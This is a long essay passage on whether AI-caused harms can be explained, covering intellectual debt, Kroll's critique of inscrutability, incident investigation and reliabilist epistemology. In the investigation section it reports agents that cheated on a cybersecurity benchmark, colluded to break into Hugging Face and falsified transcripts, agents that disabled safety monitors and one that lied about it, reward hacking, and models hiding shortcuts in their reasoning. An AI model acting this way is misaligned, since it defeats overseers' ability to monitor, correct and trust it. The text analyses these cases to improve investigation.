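The Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) presents an idea from Jonathan Zittrain, who studies law and computing at Harvard. He argues that people run up intellectual debt when they accept answers that seem right without trying to find out why. This resembles technical debt, which engineers take on when a quick fix to a program saves time now but creates more work later. Intellectual debt has long existed in medicine. For example, people took aspirin for most of a century before scientists could explain how it works.

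One of Zittrain's worries is how systems interact. Twenty systems can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a company that tests each system alone tests none of these combinations. His example is a used book about the genetics of flies, which the biologist Michael Eisen found on Amazon in 2011 for more than $1.7 million. Two sellers set their prices by rule. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, apparently to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 127.059% of the first seller's price, perhaps because it had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order.

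Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27, in every round of changes. At that rate, a $50 book costs about $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

Eisen was able to work this out from a few days of prices, without seeing either program, because each rule was a single multiplication. If the sellers had used neural networks that responded to hundreds of signals, he might never have found the exact rules. But he could still have seen that the two prices were pushing each other up, and either seller could have prevented a repeat by setting a maximum price.

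People can also work out later why something works, as they did with aspirin. Zittrain's idea of intellectual debt therefore supports the claim that some things have not yet been explained, and gives a reason to expect their number to grow, but it doesn't show that any of them are impossible to explain.

### How much the argument claims

"Some social effects can't be explained" could mean several things. The lender's refusals of widowed applicants can illustrate the differences:

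| What varies | Weaker claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| the kind of obstacle | nobody can explain the refusals with the time, money and methods available | no human being could ever explain them |
| the number of effects | this is true of some effects | this is true of most effects |
| the missing detail | people know that the summaries led to the refusals, but not why the model wrote them that way | people can't even tell that the summaries had anything to do with it |

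These claims can be combined in eight ways, and Schliesser comes close to the weaker claim in every row. He says only that opacity makes it very difficult, and "sometimes" perhaps impossible, to work back from a failure. He accepts that people can discover how a model's output contributed to a disaster, but thinks they may not be able to establish with confidence which instructions or internal states led to that output.

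The claim that no human could ever explain a social effect would require something like Fazi's thesis that people could not form a network's abstractions. Even that thesis would not be enough, because people may be able to explain a social effect without understanding the network. The claim that most social effects exceed human explanation also looks doubtful, because researchers have learned so much from experiments and from changing a label.

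The weaker claims still matter in practice. If the manager knows that the summaries caused the refusals, she can apologise to the applicants and stop using the summaries, but to keep using them she has to know what to change.

### Kroll on purposes and outcomes

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because people build each system for a purpose and somebody decides that it is good enough to use. An investigator can ask what the designers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and why they trusted the result, which Kroll calls intensional understanding. An investigator can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects, which Kroll calls extensional understanding. The terms come from logic, where a set can be defined by a rule or by a list of its members. Neither kind of understanding requires anyone to follow the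 model's steps, so Kroll thinks the inability to follow them matters little.

One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people under arrest are to be arrested again, which American courts use in decisions about bail. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Kroll notes that this difference follows from the arrest rates together with the requirement that a score mean the same for everyone. Some invented figures show how:

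| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| people | 300 | 300 |
| people with a new arrest | 150 | 100 |
| high-risk rating, new arrest | 90 | 60 |
| high-risk rating, no new arrest | 60 | 40 |

In both groups, a high-risk rating is correct 60% of the time, and the program identifies 60% of the people with a new arrest. But among people with no new arrest, it wrongly rates 40% as high-risk in group A (60 of 150) and 20% in group B (40 of 200). Any program with the same two success rates would produce this difference in these groups, whatever steps it used, so the explanation is complete without describing those steps.

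The premise that social effects depend on a model's steps has a more general problem. If the lender replaced its scoring model with an enormous table listing the score the model would give every possible application, the plumber would receive the same refusal and the town would change in the same way. The steps affect the town only through the outputs. They become important when someone needs to know what the outputs would be in cases that nobody has tried, as an institution that wants to prevent a repeat often does. A better premise would be that some effects depend on aspects of a model's behaviour that nobody can discover from its outputs in time.

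Kroll also argues that opacity reflects power and choice. Advertising companies often can't say why a certain person saw a certain advertisement, but they could have designed their systems to record the reason. Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) give an example of secrecy that was unrelated to the model's complexity. The European Commission funded iBorderCtrl, a project to develop an AI lie detector for border checks. When a member of the European Parliament requested documents that included the project's ethics assessment, the authorities refused because they considered the information commercially valuable. Foryciarz and colleagues add that many systems notorious for bias used simple statistical methods, so their makers had no technical reason to call them black boxes.

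Kroll also objects to treating the effects of computer systems as unforeseeable, like an unexpected form of pollution, because this "pre-apologizes" for failures. Journalism experts or political activists may foresee the spread of fake news on a platform much better than its programmers do, so a company can ask them. Schliesser partly agrees, since he takes from Plato's *Phaedrus* the idea that inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do to society. Firms may well use the argument about inexplicable effects as an excuse, so their claims should be examined closely, but that doesn't make the argument false.

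Schliesser can accept Kroll's conclusion that no system is *wholly* inscrutable, because an investigator may know a system's purpose, design and overall results and still be unable to explain one harmful pattern. Kroll concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand at the level of their mechanisms, that designers can't foresee everything, and that no audit is certain to uncover how a program works. He calls it malpractice to build a system without the means to understand it, but even if someone is to blame for the opacity, the manager still has to deal with it.

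When Kroll wrote in 2018, most systems had a specific purpose, such as predicting defaults. A reader of Schliesser's June post who works in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and decisions, points out that this no longer holds for language models. Their makers first train them to predict text, then adjust them to meet standards that outsiders don't know. Users then use them for quite different problems. The maker's purpose therefore explains less about the contents of the lender's summaries than the label "default" explains about its credit scores. The lender still chose to use the model for summaries and can test it for that purpose. For example, it could add a sentence about a bereavement to each of 1,000 letters and compare the summaries with and without it. This test would have revealed the problem before any widow applied, but only if somebody had thought to run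 it.

### Experts, clerks and auditors

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schliesser's June post, says that much of the opacity of relying on language models resembles that of relying on human experts. A patient can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, and a minister can't follow an economist's. Easwaran adds that earlier computerisation made many things more transparent. On this view, language models undo some of that progress rather than intensify a long trend toward opacity.

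Schliesser agrees about the experts and says the similarity is part of his own argument, but he disputes the history. In his view, computerisation removed some opacity but generally created more elsewhere. For example, people built many databases to make things transparent, and now hardly anyone knows how to maintain them. This disagreement affects the word "intensify" more than the conclusion. If an office was easy to survey in 2020 and is hard to survey now, its manager is in the same position whether the change continues a trend or reverses one.

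Easwaran's comparison still weakens the argument, because societies have relied on experts for centuries and have often explained and corrected their mistakes. The argument raises a special concern about models only if they differ from experts in some way that matters.

One possible difference between experts and chatbots is that people have ways of telling whether to trust an expert. According to the Prindle Institute (2023), non-experts look at credentials and achievements, and at whether the person gives reasons and responds to criticism. A chatbot readily gives reasons and responds to criticism, but its reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding two numbers by the method taught in school when it had used a different one. So a test that works fairly well for surgeons may mislead people about chatbots. This is a problem for anyone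 who relies on the chatbot's own explanation, though an institution can test the model directly.

Scale is another difference. Suppose the plumber applies to three lenders, and each has its own loan officer with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing her. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three use the same model, with the same 5% error rate, it is 1 in 20. Human experts also share prejudices and textbooks, so their mistakes are never completely unrelated. But when experts disagree, people have a reason to look for a mistake. If every lender uses the same model, that disagreement may never occur.

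Farrell and Shalizi argue that bureaucracies and models both have to simplify the world, but a bureaucracy usually writes its categories on a form. With a language model, they say, it is practically impossible to know which aspects of the information are filtered out, so the loss is especially hard to make up for. They expect that people may know AI is doing something to them that they don't like, but struggle to say what.

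They compare this to the trouble that farmers had with grain dealers in nineteenth-century Chicago. Suppose wheat with up to 2% dirt counted as top grade. A farmer whose wheat had 3% dirt received a lower price than one whose wheat had 1%, but the owner of the grain elevator, a large storehouse, could mix equal amounts of the two and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical system was rigged. Historians have since explained it clearly. The case supports the claim that people may be unable to explain an effect while suffering from it, but counts against the claim that nobody ever will.

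D. S. Battistoli, another reader of Schliesser's June post, gives a different reply to the comparison with bureaucracies. A ruler who wants to know why officials made a decision can send an auditor. The officials may lie or forget, but in principle the auditor can find out. Battistoli believes that no auditor could do this for a language model, however long the investigation took, and that the only safeguard may be to keep a parallel human bureaucracy ready to take over.

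This contrast between language models and human officials is too sharp. Researchers have partly traced the steps behind a language model's outputs for some texts, and Schliesser doesn't want to rule out better auditing in future. Human officials can't always report what moved them either. An auditor can also rerun a stored model on thousands of slightly different letters, which would be impossible with an official. Kroll says engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers. The only reason the lender's auditor can't rerun the old model is that nobody kept it.

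Battistoli's own example is a tool Amazon used to try to work out what to look for in new employees, based on past applications and the later performance of the people it had hired. The company had tended to hire and promote men. The tool learned to mark down CVs that contained terms referring to women, and to favour words such as "conquered". According to Battistoli, Amazon retrained it repeatedly, could not fix the problem, and finally abandoned it.

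Amazon could explain this effect in outline, since it had a good idea of what in its data was causing the trouble. But the company could prevent a repeat only by giving up the tool, which shows that such an explanation may not be enough to repair a system.

Only the weak version of the argument therefore survives. Sometimes the people responsible for a system will know roughly how it caused harm, but will be unable to find out in time which details to change. This is more likely when a model is used for purposes that nobody tested it for, and when the institution no longer has the records, the old model or the staff who could have helped. An institution can avoid much of this problem by keeping those records, models and staff. Estimating how often investigators would still fail to find the cause requires studying actual failures, since neither the history of bureaucracy nor the definition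 of opacity can settle the question.

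## Finding the cause after a system fails

Schliesser's argument relies on the premise that investigators often can't trace the cause when a language model contributes to a failure. He contrasts this with aviation, where engineers have learned a great deal by working backwards from crashes. In 2026, investigators tried the same approach with several AI system failures, and we can check the premise against their results.

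### How investigators work out why an aircraft crashed

Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders. One stores readings such as altitude, airspeed and control positions, and another stores cockpit sound. Schliesser, who learned about this from George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, points out that the recorders often aren't enough to establish the cause of a crash. Investigators may also have to collect the wreckage and reassemble it in a hangar. This is a form of reverse engineering, which means reconstructing something hidden from its visible effects.

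In 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people on board. Both flight recorders stopped at the moment of the explosion. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board reassembled much of the aircraft and traced the explosion to fuel vapour in the centre wing tank. They never established what ignited the vapour, but thought a short circuit was the most likely source. Regulators later required airlines to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable, which reduces the risk of an explosion whatever the source of the spark.

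Smith defends this kind of precaution in general. Being unable to rule out a factor can be reason enough to guard against it, even if nothing shows that it caused the crash. Such caution makes sense when another failure could kill hundreds of people, but it is expensive, because 20 possible causes may require 20 precautions. Opacity therefore doesn't have to stop people learning from a failure, but it can add to the expense by leaving more possible causes to guard against.

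### A recorder for machines

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. If a care robot failed to help someone who had fallen, the recorder might show that the robot's camera never detected the person, or that the camera did detect the person but the robot kept charging its battery. Engineers would look for a fault in the camera in the first case and in the robot's priorities in the second. Winfield and Jirotka argued that people need such records to establish who is responsible for an accident.

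Schliesser writes that language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost. A model is easier to record than an aircraft in one respect, because investigators can rerun a stored model, which they can't do with a crashed flight. Interpreting the record is harder, because the numbers inside a model don't have plain meanings the way a recorded airspeed does.

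Replaying an agent is harder. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands or sending emails, through the software around it. To replay its actions, an investigator also needs a record of everything it received while it ran, including web pages and messages from other agents.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it until December 2027. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't require anyone to record or interpret the model's internal activity. Six months may also be too short. The charity that noticed the refusals of widowed applicants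 took two years to do so, and by then an organisation that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted most of the evidence.

OpenAI keeps much fuller records of its own agents, including the reasoning they write. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents in depth. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should examine the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced them.

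### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Because this text is mostly in ordinary language, it is the closest thing investigators have to a readable record of what led up to a failure.

A model's account of its own work can be very useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read the reasoning of another and look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The monitoring model can be weaker than the one it monitors, as when GPT-4o monitored OpenAI's o3-mini. But a model's account can be false, like Haiku's description of how it had added two numbers.

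*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how often models leave out something that affected their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning would mention it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

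Both models' written reasoning was less faithful on the harder of two sets of questions, even though models may need the written steps to solve hard questions. In another test, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

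These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results show why an investigator shouldn't conclude much when a model doesn't mention a hint. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint affected an answer. If the model mentions a quarter of the hints that affect it and none of the others, the lack of a mention lowers that chance only to about 43%.

Training can make the written record of a model's reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. During training, words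 related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who counted only the words would have thought that the model was cheating much less. But in a similar Google run, where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, and nobody had to interpret the weights to make it.

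Even after this training, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading. But an investigator who didn't know about the penalty would have trusted that reasoning too much. Anthropic apparently made the same mistake as Google, according to a forum post titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought).

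### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested many agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve secret text, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

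METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

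The investigators used these records to reconstruct much of what led to the attack. ExploitGym reports that about 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags they had obtained improperly. OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they expected.

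METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. The agents' written reasoning supports this. Stolen solutions would also have been of little use to them, because they could already produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This second argument does not depend on whether the written reasoning accurately reflected why the agents acted.

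The same motive doesn't explain every agent's behaviour equally well. One of the main organisers also hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs it had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Among 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

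Agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out forgeries that were harder to detect. The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. If that is right, OpenAI helped preserve some of the best evidence by avoiding Google's mistake.

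Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but was not confident it would have noticed if it had been. METR also says that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

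About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers, so METR could not run it again under different conditions, such as with only solvable tasks or with a statement that nobody would check the transcripts. The investigators could see that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, but could not measure how much those tasks increased cheating.

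METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted one another's requests, but METR did not investigate this. So some of the gaps in METR's account come from limits OpenAI set, and don't show that the missing causes are impossible to find. This supports Kroll's view that opacity is partly a matter of power and choice.

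### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI published a report on two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work. One had been instructed not to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, and stopped a safety monitor from alerting staff. The other removed a monitor while copying a design from existing code, then told the user it had not removed it.

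ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The instructions were therefore part of the cause, but they can't be the whole cause, at least in the first case. Zorz's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the first agent initially interpreted the rule about messages as not covering safety alerts, and later as covering them. The rule was the same both times, so something else must explain the change.

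OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, but it is considering at least two possibilities. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. The company has also suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the models try too hard to finish a task.

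OpenAI plans to look for a cause in three ways. One is to build paired evaluations, which presumably means tests that are alike except for one feature. For example, researchers could give agents 100 tasks in which a safety monitor gets in the way and 100 in which an unimportant component gets in the way just as much. If the agents removed the monitor 12 times and the other component 11 times, there would be little sign that they were trying to evade monitoring in particular. If they removed the monitor 12 times and the other component only once, evasion would be a much more plausible explanation.

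The second method is resampling, or restarting an agent from the same point many times to see how it continues. The agent that changed its decision might do so in two runs out of 100, or in 90. Researchers could then remove a sentence from its instructions or earlier reasoning, rerun the agent, and count the changes again. This would show whether the sentence affected the decision, even if the agent never mentioned it.

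The third way to find the cause is to examine the models' internal activity. If researchers find a pattern that predicts when an agent will disable a monitor, they will still have to test whether the pattern causes that decision, by changing the pattern and seeing whether the decision changes.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has taken precautions that don't depend on the answer, much as regulators did with the fuel tanks. It has updated an automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable this monitoring. It also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of work its agents do, and to stop any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

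### Which causes investigators can recover

The causes that were easiest for investigators to find were outside the models. Instructions and messages are stored as text, and engineers can check what access they gave an agent. OpenAI, for example, found that it had not properly enforced monitoring on the new jobs its agents started. These are causes in the ordinary sense, because changing them can prevent a failure, and they are often the ones somebody is responsible for.

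Investigators can sometimes identify incentives in training as well, but they need the right comparison. Google could connect its model's silence to a penalty because it had a similar training run without one. This is much harder for a company that has trained only one version of a model, or for an outside investigator who isn't allowed to ask about training. Even a good comparison shows only that an incentive made a kind of behaviour more common, not that it explains what an agent did in a particular case.

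So far, investigators have had much less success in finding what inside a model led to a particular decision. They can read an agent's stated reasons, but these may leave out something important. They also can't yet tell whether OpenAI's two agents misunderstood their instructions or had a more general tendency to avoid monitoring. Resampling and paired tests may still answer that question without a full account of the model's inner workings.

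These cases support a narrower version of Schliesser's premise. Investigators learned a good deal about why the failures happened, but they could not trace the causes all the way through the model. We can't infer from these cases how often investigators can learn this much, because companies and investigators choose which incidents to study, and these were serious or surprising enough to attract attention. OpenAI also had advantages that most organisations lack, such as access to its models' weights and training.

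The importance of knowing the cause depends on what one wants to prevent. OpenAI can block attempts to disable a monitor without knowing why agents make them. If the agents misunderstood their instructions, the block and clearer wording may be enough. If they have a general tendency to avoid oversight, they may next do so in a way the block does not cover.

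## Relying on systems that nobody can fully explain

People rely on most machines without knowing how they work. A patient who reads a high temperature on a thermometer believes she has a fever without asking how the thermometer works. She is justified because such thermometers are nearly always right and somebody has checked them. Some philosophers think the same kind of evidence can justify believing an opaque model's output.

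### Belief based on reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call their version of this view computational reliabilism. They adapted it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine gives no such assurance. Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher is justified in believing the result of a reliable computer simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, without having to examine its steps.

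Goldman's theory allows a child to learn her temperature from a good thermometer without having any idea why it is reliable. Durán and Formanek expect more of scientists, who should be able to give reasons for thinking that a method is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check the program's calculations and compare its results with measurements;
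- robustness analysis, which looks at whether several different models agree on a result, and why;
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- expert knowledge.

These sources differ in strength. Expert knowledge is weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, whereas verification is based on mathematics. Each source must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. But the same is true of thermometers, so the problem is hardly unique to computers.

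In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and data handling. The second is how well a program incorporates scientific knowledge, and the third is whether its results survive debate and replication in the relevant communities.

Durán needs all three because a program can be accurate even when there is no good reason to believe its outputs. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result evidently reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because it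 had no connection to what researchers know about crime, and because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions.

A simpler objection doesn't need a theory of crime. Suppose one adult in 100 is a criminal, and the network is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. Among 10,000 adults, it will flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so although the network is usually right, only about 16% of the people it flags are criminals.

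Durán uses the case to argue that transparency would not have helped. Wu and Zhang could have listed every facial measurement the network used and still had no reason to think that those measurements reveal criminality. This is true, but seeing inside a model may still expose a bad process. If the network had turned out to rely on lighting or clothes, nobody would have needed a larger study to reject it.

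### One wrong face

Humphreys had favoured a form of reliabilism, but in a 2020 lecture he argued that a high success rate is not enough, because some serious errors are too rare to affect it much. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates the objection with a program that matches faces for the police. Suppose it has been right 9,999 times and then wrongly matches an innocent person. Its success rate falls from 100% to 99.99%, which still counts as reliable by that measure. Humphreys held that a single error of this kind can justify no longer treating the program as a source of knowledge, much as an expert's outrageous blunder can make us doubt their understanding of the subject.

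The error does less harm if detectives treat a match only as a lead and then test the suspect's DNA. The objection becomes more serious as courts give such programs more weight in cases without DNA evidence.

Durán replies that we should find out which kind of failure occurred before we give up on the program. The recommended response depends on the answer:

| What went wrong | Example | Response |
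|---|---|---|
| a random fault | a passing hardware error changes one result | run the program again, and keep relying on it unless the error recurs |
| a change in conditions | people start wearing surgical masks | suspend judgement until the masks come off or the program can handle them |
| a wrong indicator of reliability | accuracy alone seems to support judging criminality from faces | adopt a better indicator, and drop beliefs that fail by it |
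| a missing indicator | NarxCare, a program that scores the risk of drug misuse, flags a woman because her pets' prescriptions are in her name | have doctors check and debate serious outputs, and let them overrule the program |

Running a face-matching program again is of limited use when it has wrongly matched two people, because it will normally give the same answer for the same photographs. A second run can catch a temporary hardware fault, but if the answer is the same, the police still won't know what caused the error or how many other people it affects. They would learn more by trying other photographs of the same two people.

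Some programs cannot be run again if they fail. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to store a velocity reading in a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767. The software had earned its excellent record on Ariane 4, which flew differently. Durán attributes the failure to a wrong indicator of reliability, not to bad luck.

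Durán accepts that these responses probably don't cover every serious error, and that letting communities overrule a program partly returns the job to people. But Durán thinks Humphreys comes close to asking for a certainty no theory of knowledge can provide. That seems fair, since we don't stop trusting our eyesight after mistaking a stranger for a friend. Still, most of Durán's reply is about what to do after the program has named an innocent person.

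Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, suggest a way to set the standard beforehand. They argue that how reliable a process must be depends on what is at stake. Their example is a person who drives past a crowded bank on a Friday and remembers that it also opens on Saturdays. This memory is good enough if a late deposit would cost a small fine, but the person ought to check if it would be disastrous. Similarly, an error rate that is fine for sorting holiday photographs may be far too high for arresting people.

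The significance of an error rate also depends on how many comparisons the program makes. Suppose it wrongly declares a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons. A false match is very unlikely if an officer compares a photograph with one suspect, but a search of a database of a million faces will produce about ten false matches. A match from the same program can therefore be good evidence in one investigation and nearly worthless as proof in another.

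Schmidt and Blatt also think that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. When a robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain there is a door, while a developer who knows the robot's weaknesses will look again. KIARA, a German project they discuss, develops robots to explore places with dangerous radiation. The robot's map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory that looks safe on the screen.

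Most users, and nearly everyone whom a system affects, can't assess any of this for themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to do it for them by certifying both the systems and the training of the people who operate them. The certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists a system's main parts and design choices and the problems its developers expect. Reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency, although it reduces the need for it.

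### No answer key for a town

All these tests require cases where somebody knows the right answer. The police can test the face-matching program on photographs of known people. The lender can compare its model's scores with repayments, but only for the applicants it accepted, so it will never learn whether the plumber would have repaid.

It isn't clear what a right answer would be for the fall in home ownership. Nobody has a list of towns labelled with their correct level of home ownership, and people disagree about what that level should be. But if the lender predicts that its model will not reduce home ownership among the self-employed, researchers can test that forecast by comparing towns.

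Even a perfect record proves little, however, when there are so few towns to compare. If a process fails at a rate p, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often reject any rate that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. By that standard, 10,000 consecutive correct matches rule out a failure rate above about 0.03%, while five consecutive towns without harm rule out only rates above about 45%. Towns also differ in more ways than identity photographs do, so even a long run of successes would be a less reliable basis for predicting what will happen in the next town.

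Reliable outputs do not guarantee good effects either. Durán describes a network, which Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed in 2015, that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for different patients. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were correct, so the network would have passed any test on past records. But hospitals treat people with asthma differently, and doctors may assume that such predictions compare patients who receive the same care. If extra care keeps these patients safe, a hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would take away the care that made the scores low.

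Computational reliabilism therefore does not carry over directly from outputs to social effects, but it might apply to the methods people use to forecast and monitor those effects. For example, a regulator could require the lender to try its model in a few randomly chosen branches first. Trials of this kind have a long track record, even though the model has none for social effects. The regulator could also require the lender to keep its old procedure ready, because a process that catches harm early and can be reversed doesn't have to be right as often.

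### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque tool

Koskinen thinks that science depends on trust as well as reliability. Many philosophers say that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. A biologist who can't check a statistician's work trusts the statistician to be honest and careful, and can hold them responsible for fraud. On this view, using an instrument also involves trusting people, just as crossing a bridge involves trusting its engineers rather than the bridge.

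Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks the network because nobody fully grasps how the tool works, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. This matters especially when a tool's classifications involve value judgements. For instance, two medical models might both be wrong 5% of the time, but one might mostly miss cancers while the other mostly raises false alarms. Somebody should be able to answer for the choice between them. In Koskinen's view, Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque programs but don't address responsibility.

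In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that Koskinen asks for too much. Parents don't fully understand why their three-year-old acts as they do, and the child's brain is more complex than any AI, yet the parents have to answer for any damage the child causes. Scientists don't fully know what leads them to their own conclusions either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, they couldn't take responsibility even for their own judgement. Peters thinks it is enough that people can design, monitor and control a tool so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He also warns that Koskinen's standard would let developers deny responsibility for their products on the grounds that the products are opaque.

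Koskinen answered that a scientist must be able to describe, when asked, the basis and criteria of a classification. Developers may well be morally or legally responsible for a tool, but that includes responsibility for building something they can't answer for in an informed way.

In a second reply in *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. When asked for her reasons, she points to deposits in a certain part of the brain and mentions her training and excellent record. Her colleagues accept this, although it doesn't tell them what went on in her head. Peters argues that explanation methods can likewise point to the features a model used, and that developers can test whether those features matter, for example by masking them.

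Peters is right that complete understanding is too strict a condition, but his example of the parents proves less than he suggests. A neighbour whose window is broken can demand money from the parents without having any reason to trust the child near the new window. The neuroradiologist is a better comparison, but her colleagues can look at the deposits themselves and know how they relate to Alzheimer's. A highlighted patch on a heatmap may have no such meaning, and some heatmaps hardly depend on what a network has learned. Peters also says agreement between methods such as LIME and SHAP is a reason for confidence, but methods can agree and still be wrong. Masking the features is a much better test.

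He also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees. A hospital could then say that its staff can answer for a model's performance on common diseases but not on rare ones, which is more useful than deciding whether to trust the model as a whole.

### Trusting a track record in medicine

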